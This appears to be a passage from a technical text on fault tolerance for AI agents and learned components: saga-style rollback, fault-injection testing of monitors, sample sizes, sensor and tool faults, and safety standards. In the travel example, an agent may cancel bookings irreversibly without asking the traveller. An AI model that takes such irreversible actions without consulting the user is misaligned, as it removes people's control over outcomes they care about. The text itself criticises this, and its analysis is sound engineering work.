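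2. The program saves the itinerary and logs the flight booking as "pending" with the key A1.
3. The flight call times out. The program asks the airline about A1, finds a confirmed booking and marks it as complete. A retry without the key could have bought a second ticket.
4. The program logs the hotel booking under the key A2, and the hotel confirms it.
5. The car company replies that its server is busy. After a short wait, the program tries again and learns that no cars are left. A second company has none either.
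6. The program cancels the hotel, then the flight, and checks the status of both. The traveller gets back 700 of the 740 euros.
7. The program restores the itinerary file but keeps the log, and tells the model what happened. Without that information, the agent might start booking the same trip again.

The cancellations in the sixth step may be impossible to reverse, since another customer can take the seat. The traveller had made clear that the trip depended on the car. Otherwise, the agent should have asked before cancelling whether to keep the flight and hotel and use taxis instead.

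Booking the flight last would have avoided the cancellation fee, although the fare might have risen in the meantime. If the hotel booking fails 3% of the time and the car booking 10%, about one trip in eight ends with a cancelled flight when the flight is booked first, which costs about 5 euros per trip on average.

Database researchers call such a sequence a saga, a term from a 1987 paper by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem. An ordinary database transaction makes either all its changes or none, but it may have to keep other users away from the data until it finishes. An airline won't hold a seat that way while an agent looks for a car. A saga instead completes each step separately and pairs it with a compensating action. If T₁ and T₂ are the flight and hotel bookings, C₁ and C₂ their cancellations, and the third step fails, the full sequence is

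T₁, T₂, C₂, C₁.

Undoing an agent's steps in reverse order matters when a later step depends on an earlier one. A drawback of undoing steps afterwards is that other people see the intermediate states. For example, a hotel may have turned away another guest before the agent cancelled its booking.

### Robust Agent Compensation

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) presents software that adds this kind of recovery to existing agents. RAC logs every tool call. If a call fails, RAC retries it when the error seems temporary, then asks a language model for an alternative tool. If the alternative also fails, RAC compensates for all completed actions in reverse order and adds a report to the agent's conversation.

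To do this, RAC needs a record that "cancel flight" reverses "book flight", and that the cancellation requires the confirmation number from the booking. The agent's developer can supply this information, or the tool's developer can include it in the tool's description. If neither has, RAC uses a language model to infer it, and the result may be wrong.

On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, RAC succeeded in 97% of airline cases, 100% of retail cases and 99% of telecom cases, compared with 82%, 90% and 45% for a plain agent. Declining a task without leaving side effects also counted as success. SagaLLM, an earlier system that plans the whole task and its compensations in advance, did about as well as RAC.

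The differences were larger on three new problems whose failures were not mentioned in the instructions. The table gives the number of successes in three runs, first with Gemini 2.5 Flash, then with the more capable GPT-5.4.

| Problem | Plain agent | Agent told how to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine breaks down temporarily | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| A machine breaks down permanently | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 0 | 3, 3 |
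| The third of three flight bookings fails | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |

In the third problem, as in the travel example, the agent has to cancel the first two bookings. RAC managed this twice with the weaker model and never with the stronger one. With the weaker model, it averaged about 15 compensations per run, although a single attempt needs only two. The agent may have booked and cancelled the same flights repeatedly, which could be expensive with real tickets.

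The claim that RAC is 1.5 to 8 times as efficient as existing methods on complex problems needs independent confirmation. Three runs are too few to rank the systems. If two successes were distributed at random among three RAC runs and three runs of a plain agent, RAC would get both one time in five. Three of the four researchers work for WSO2, the company that published RAC, and the team had to repair SagaLLM's code before testing it. They also report RAC's success on one scheduling problem as three out of three in one table and one out of three in another.

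The design leaves three gaps. One is that RAC assumes a tool without a known compensation has no side effects. Perera and colleagues defend this by noting that printing a message cannot be undone either, and that raising an error each time would disrupt normal use. But the same rule lets an agent send an email that nobody can recall. A list like the one above would distinguish the email from the printed message.

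RAC also undoes everything, even if the user would rather keep part of the result. In the published procedure, a failed compensation ends the rollback, so if the hotel refused the cancellation, the flight would stay booked too. It would be safer to record the failure, cancel the flight anyway and pass the hotel booking to a person.

Recovery starts only when something signals an error. RAC can use a language model to look for wrong results, but the reported tests focus on failures such as breakdowns and rejected bookings. A step that returned a wrong price would be logged as completed if nothing detected the error.

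### Faults that stay in memory

Some agents keep notes from one task to the next, so an error in a note can affect their work for weeks. Suppose an agent wrongly records on 1 March that a traveller always wants non-refundable fares, and somebody discovers the mistake on 20 March. Correcting the note is easy, but by then the agent has made 60 bookings. If the log lists which notes the agent used for each booking, the team may have to review only nine bookings instead of all 60 (illustrative numbers). The wrong preference may also survive in summaries that the agent wrote from the note.

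*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works on agents with lasting memory. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information, but only 27 offered any form of rollback. None of the coded works reported how often recovery succeeded after stored information had become corrupted, or what resources it took. Kraishan and Zhu and colleagues measured an easier case, recovery from a tool fault within a single task.

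Even the figure of 27 is generous, because it combines restoring an agent's notes, compensating for a half-finished task and reversing a completed action in the outside world. Ding and colleagues consider reversal the rarest of the three. They mention newer proposals to measure how accurately an agent's memory can be recovered and how long a group of agents takes to recover after its reasoning drifts. Neither measure would show whether a completed action had been reversed, such as whether the traveller got the money back.

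## Testing detection and recovery by injecting faults

Fault injection means causing faults on purpose during a test and recording what the system does. Without it, a team may wait years for real faults to test its monitor and fallback, and may never learn of the faults that the monitor misses. Engineers have long used fault injection on computers and live internet services, and it works on learned components with a few changes.

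### The test procedure

Suppose a team wants to test the invoice reader against wrong amounts. Its injector, a small program between the model and the monitor, swaps two neighbouring digits in the total, so that 1,840 euros becomes 1,480. The procedure is:

1. List the faults to test, going through data, training, weights, hardware, serving software, inputs and tools.
2. Inject one fault at a chosen point, such as the total on the 40th invoice of a batch.
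3. Check that the fault took effect.
4. Record whether the monitor raised an alarm, and how long after the injection.
5. Record whether the fallback took over, whether the correct amount reached the accounts, and when normal service returned.
6. Run the same batch without the fault and record any alarms.

Without the sixth step, the fault-free run, a monitor that flags everything would get a perfect score. This run also shows whether the fault caused the harm. The injector can have bugs, so Kraishan first ran a self-test to confirm that each fault fired exactly once and that clean runs contained no faults.

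The table shows an illustrative result for 400 injections.

| What happened | Trials |
|---|---|
| Injector swapped two digits | 400 |
| Amount changed | 300 |
| Monitor raised an alarm | 270 |
| Alarm came before payment | 255 |
| Fallback took over before payment | 250 |
| Company paid the correct amount | 230 |

In 100 trials the two digits were the same, so there was no change to detect. Detection coverage is therefore 255 of the other 300, or 85%. Counting the 100 harmless trials as successes would raise it to 89%. The company paid the correct amount in only 77% of those 300 trials. Of the 70 failures, 45 came from missed or late alarms, 5 from the switch and 20 from the fallback's own misreadings, so the team should work on the monitor first.

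### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose the monitor detects each injected fault with probability c. If the trials are independent, it detects all n faults with probability cⁿ. To claim coverage of at least 99% with 95% confidence, the team needs enough trials that a monitor with only 99% coverage would pass by luck at most 5% of the time:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.07.

The team therefore needs 299 injections without a miss. Quality engineers use the same rule to decide how many products to inspect. Quality Digest gives the general formula as n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R), where C is the confidence level and R is the reliability to be demonstrated.

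| Coverage to show with 95% confidence | Injections if none may be missed | Injections if one may be missed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The team has to choose a column before testing starts. Accendo Reliability warns that the zero-failure formula no longer applies once a failure has occurred. If a team plans for no misses in 299 trials, but extends the test to 473 after a single miss and passes the monitor if there are no more, a monitor with 99% coverage has about a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

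A monitor's true coverage also has to be well above the claimed 99% for it to pass reliably. A monitor with 99.5% coverage has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a miss, and one with 99.9% coverage has a 74% chance. Failing the test therefore does not show that coverage is below 99%.

It is easy to run trials that are not independent. Suppose a team injects a frozen camera image ten times in each of 30 street scenes, and the result is always the same within a scene. The team has run 300 trials but has only 30 independent results, which support a claim of about 90%. Varying the time of injection, the severity, the weather and the traffic produces more information than replaying one scene.

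The same formula applies to false alarms. To show that fewer than 1% of fault-free runs trigger one, the team needs 299 such runs without an alarm.

### Faults that nobody listed

Passing 299 trials supports a claim only about the faults on the team's list, in the proportions the team injected them. If all 299 were crashes, the result provides no evidence about silent faults. Coverage differs between kinds of fault, so a claim about each kind needs its own 299 trials.

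The number of trials grows quickly with the number of faults. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) presents a free toolkit that can inject 94 faults into recorded sensor data (41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar), each at four levels of severity. Supporting a separate 99% claim for each fault would take 28,106 trials in total, or 112,424 for a separate claim at each severity. A sensible team would use most of its trials on the faults that are common or dangerous.

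Even this long list is incomplete. Let u be the share of real faults that are not on the list. If the monitor has at least 99% coverage of the listed faults, the only guarantee for all faults together is

overall coverage ≥ 0.99(1 − u),

because the monitor might miss every unlisted one. With u = 10%, the guarantee is 89%, and more trials from the same list can never raise it above 90%.

The wrong label for the woman with the bicycle is a fault of this kind. Nobody would think to inject it, because the people who wrote the labelling instructions did not know they had left anything out. So the monitor could pass every test on the list and still accept the label "bicycle" in use.

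Teams can reduce u but can't measure it exactly. One way to reduce it is to inject symptoms instead of causes. Injecting a frozen image, for example, tests the response to any fault that freezes the image, such as a loose cable or a software bug that nobody has thought of. The routines of Possenti and colleagues inject symptoms. A team can also ask outsiders to choose faults without telling the monitor's designers.

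Past incidents give a rough estimate of u. For example, if 12 of the last 40 incidents had symptoms that weren't on the list at the time, the estimate is about 30%. The true value is probably higher, since some incidents go unnoticed. Lists can also be unbalanced. Possenti and colleagues point out that public driving datasets for difficult conditions mostly cover weather, with few hardware, calibration or software faults.

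### Bit flips in weights

At the lowest level, an injector flips a single bit, a 0 or 1, in the computer's memory or calculations. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) did this to three language models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion weights and tested them on 13 sets of questions. Each trial flipped one bit at a random place in either a stored weight or an intermediate result.

The timing of a fault made a large difference. On one programming test, the models solved 42.4% of the problems on average without faults. A flipped weight lowered this to 37.4% if it occurred while the model was producing the first token of its answer, but only to 41.9% at a random later step. On multiple-choice questions, later flips had almost no effect because the first token already contained the answer. A test that injects faults only at random moments would therefore underestimate the harm from a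 fault during the first token.

Huang and colleagues measured lost accuracy, not detection, but their results can help a team plan a detection test. Most single bit flips do not change whether the answer is right. If one in 20 does, a team needs to inject about 6,000 flips to get 299 that change it. Huang and colleagues also suggest generating the first token twice and comparing the copies. This could catch a temporary error in the calculation but probably not a weight that stays wrong in memory, so a team should inject both kinds of fault.

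Estimating how often bit flips anywhere in a network cause failures takes far more trials than testing one claim about a monitor. *TreeFI* (2026) reduces the number by using the weights' values to choose which flips to try. For ResNet8, a small image-recognition network, it needed 79,426 injections, which took an hour and a half. Two older sampling methods needed 753,050 and 1,043,629 injections, which took about 15 and 20 hours. All three methods gave nearly the same failure rates.

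All these results are for random bit flips. *BitFlipScope* (2025) cites an attack that lowered the score of an 8-bit version of Llama 3 8B from 67.3% to 0% by flipping three carefully chosen bits. Random trials would almost never pick those three out of the model's roughly 64 billion bits, so a team that expects attackers has to inject faults the way an attacker would.

### Corrupted inputs and failed sensors

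Researchers can simulate a sensor fault by altering the image that reaches the software, or by modeling what a particular broken part does to the sensor. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on Apollo, Baidu's driving software, which combines cameras and lidar.

They simulated 100 traffic scenarios for each fault and ran each scenario with and without the fault. They counted a safety violation only if the fault-free run of the same scenario had none. The table gives the average number of violations in each set of 100 scenarios.

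| Corrupted input | Violations | Corresponding sensor fault | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker image | 0.4 | Change in lens brightness | 0.5 |
| Fog | 0.3 | Mist on the lens | 0.2 |
| Image noise | 18.6 | Noise from a faulty image processor | 33.3 |
| Blur | 18.5 | Blur from a faulty camera circuit | 25.0 |
| Lost lidar signal | 50.6 | Missing laser beams | 60.8 |
| Camera and lidar out of alignment | 52.5 | Both sensors knocked out of position | 95.9 |

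General image corruptions represented mild faults fairly well but understated several serious ones. Testing only the camera would also have missed the system's main weakness, its sensitivity to lidar misalignment. Turning the camera slightly out of position caused 0.6 violations on average, while turning the lidar caused 95, probably because Apollo gets its distances from the lidar and has no equally good source for correcting them.

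For each fault, Tian and colleagues used a search program that kept adjusting the fault's settings, such as the angle of the lidar, to make the car behave as badly as possible. These numbers are therefore not failure rates for ordinary driving. Random settings caused fewer violations, so a search is better for finding weaknesses, but the formula that gives 299 requires trials drawn at random from realistic conditions.

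The study counted blocking other road users and failing to reach the destination as violations, along with collisions, speeding and running red lights. A car that noticed the fault and parked safely would therefore have counted as a violation. The study did not report whether Apollo detected the faults. A team testing a fallback should record harm and lost service separately, as it does with a monitor's safety gain and loss of availability.

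The researchers then recreated some of the violations with a real vehicle, using cardboard boxes in place of other road users. They covered part of the lens with paper, turned the lidar, or shone a strong torch at the front of the vehicle. On average, 60% of the selected violations recurred with the covered lens, 82% with the turned lidar and 92% with the torch, which dazzled both sensors at once. Simulation had therefore found real problems, but a team relying on it alone would also have counted some that did not recur on the road.

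### Delayed and missing services

For an agent, the injector sits between the model and its tools. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested agents on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, in 1,280 runs. At the medium setting, 17.5% of tool calls had a fault. Half of these faults were rate limits (a service refuses a call because it has received too many) or timeouts. The rest were incomplete replies, changed data formats and outdated data. A program checked the final state, for instance whether the right passenger had a confirmed seat on the cheapest flight.

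Gupta compared two agent designs. ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and Reflexion also has the agent reflect on its failures before it tries again. ReAct agents recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%) and Reflexion agents from 35 of 52 (67%). Gupta concludes that ReAct, the simpler design, is more robust, but a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in eight if the two were equally robust. The true recovery rate for ReAct could be anywhere from about 67% to 90%.

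The recovery figures of 47 and 52 cover only explicit errors. A run could also fail because a service returned an incomplete reply without an error message, but the figures leave out these silent faults, which agents handle worst.

Another test injected one kind of fault at a time, with 80 runs for each. Agents completed 79 runs with timeouts, 78 with incomplete replies and 75 with rate limits. Gupta considers rate limits the most harmful, but this ranking rests on a difference of three or four runs. Gupta also found that agents facing rate limits sometimes gave up instead of waiting and trying again.

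Rewording the request hurt performance more than most of these faults did. When Gupta added distracting details, corrections and paraphrases, Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1%. A test that injects only service failures would not reveal this drop. Both models in the study, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, date from 2024, so a team should reuse the method rather than rely on the percentages.

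Rabanser and colleagues summarise fault-injection tests by dividing the success rate with faults by the success rate without them, and cap the result at 1. An agent that falls from 90% to 81% and one that falls from 40% to 36% both score 0.9, so a reviewer needs both success rates as well as the ratio.

### What standards and the AI Act require

ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, defines diagnostic coverage as the share of a hardware part's failure rate that the safety mechanisms detect or control. Suppose a memory chip fails 100 times in a billion hours, with 90 failures of one kind and 10 of another. If the monitor detects 99% of the first kind and 50% of the second, diagnostic coverage is about 94%. A test that injected equal numbers of each kind would give about 75%, so testers need to weight injection results by how often each fault occurs. The standard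 uses 60%, 90% and 99% as reference values for low, medium and high coverage.

This works for the chip that runs a pedestrian detector, but not for wrong labels in the detector's training data, which have no failure rate per hour. Possenti and colleagues assign hardware, calibration and software faults to ISO 26262, but assign bad weather to ISO 21448, which covers functions that are inadequate even though nothing has broken. According to *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026), ISO 21448 emphasises defining the conditions in which a system may operate, detecting when it has left them and triggering a safe fallback. A reviewer can ask for trials of this detection and fallback, such as driving from clear air into fog and timing the response.

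ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this work to AI in road vehicles. It covers training data, testing and monitoring after release, and it requires a reasoned argument that the learned component is safe enough for its role. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, also relies on a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. Developers largely choose their own tests and pass marks under UL 4600, but they have to justify them. They also have to take measurements that show whether the argument still holds in operation. If the safety case assumes that a monitor catches 99% of faults and it misses 5 of the first 200 real ones, the assumption needs to be re-examined, because a monitor that good would miss at least 5 only about one time in twenty.

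The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in 2024. Under this guidance, the system should monitor whether its inputs stay within the range and distribution for which the developer has shown adequate performance, and tell users when they do not. Injecting inputs from just outside those limits tests this directly. ASTM F3269 covers the monitor, switch and fallback around an unassured function.

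Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Developers may achieve this through technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, but the article does not make redundancy compulsory or set a minimum coverage. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the deadlines. The deadline for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, has moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the deadline for AI in certain regulated products has moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Article 15 does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own approval laws.

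None of these texts provides a single pass-or-fail test for a whole system, so the reviewer still has to ask which faults the team injected and what happened.

### Questions for a reviewer

| Question | Result to ask for |
|---|---|
| Which faults did the team inject? | Number of trials for each kind, and the share of past incidents that the list would have covered |
| Did the faults take effect? | Number of trials in which the fault changed something that mattered |
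| Does the monitor detect them? | Coverage for each kind of fault, with its lower 95% confidence limit |
| Does it detect them in time? | Longest detection time plus response time, compared with the time until harm |
| How often does it raise an alarm for nothing? | False-alarm rate in runs without a fault |
| Does the fallback take over? | Share of timely alarms after which it was in control before the deadline |
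| Does the fallback work on difficult cases? | Its failure rate on the cases that the monitor flagged |
| Does correct service return? | Share of trials with a correct final state, and the time it took |
| Do the redundant parts fail together? | Number of joint failures, compared with the number expected if they were independent |
| Can the fallback cope with many alarms at once? | Longest waiting time when one fault affects the whole fleet or service |
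| Is there a clean state to return to? | Age of the oldest usable copy, compared with the longest detection time |
| Can the team undo outside actions? | Share of completed actions that it successfully reversed or compensated for |
| Do the results apply to the current version? | Number of changes to the model, monitor, prompts or tools since the last full test |
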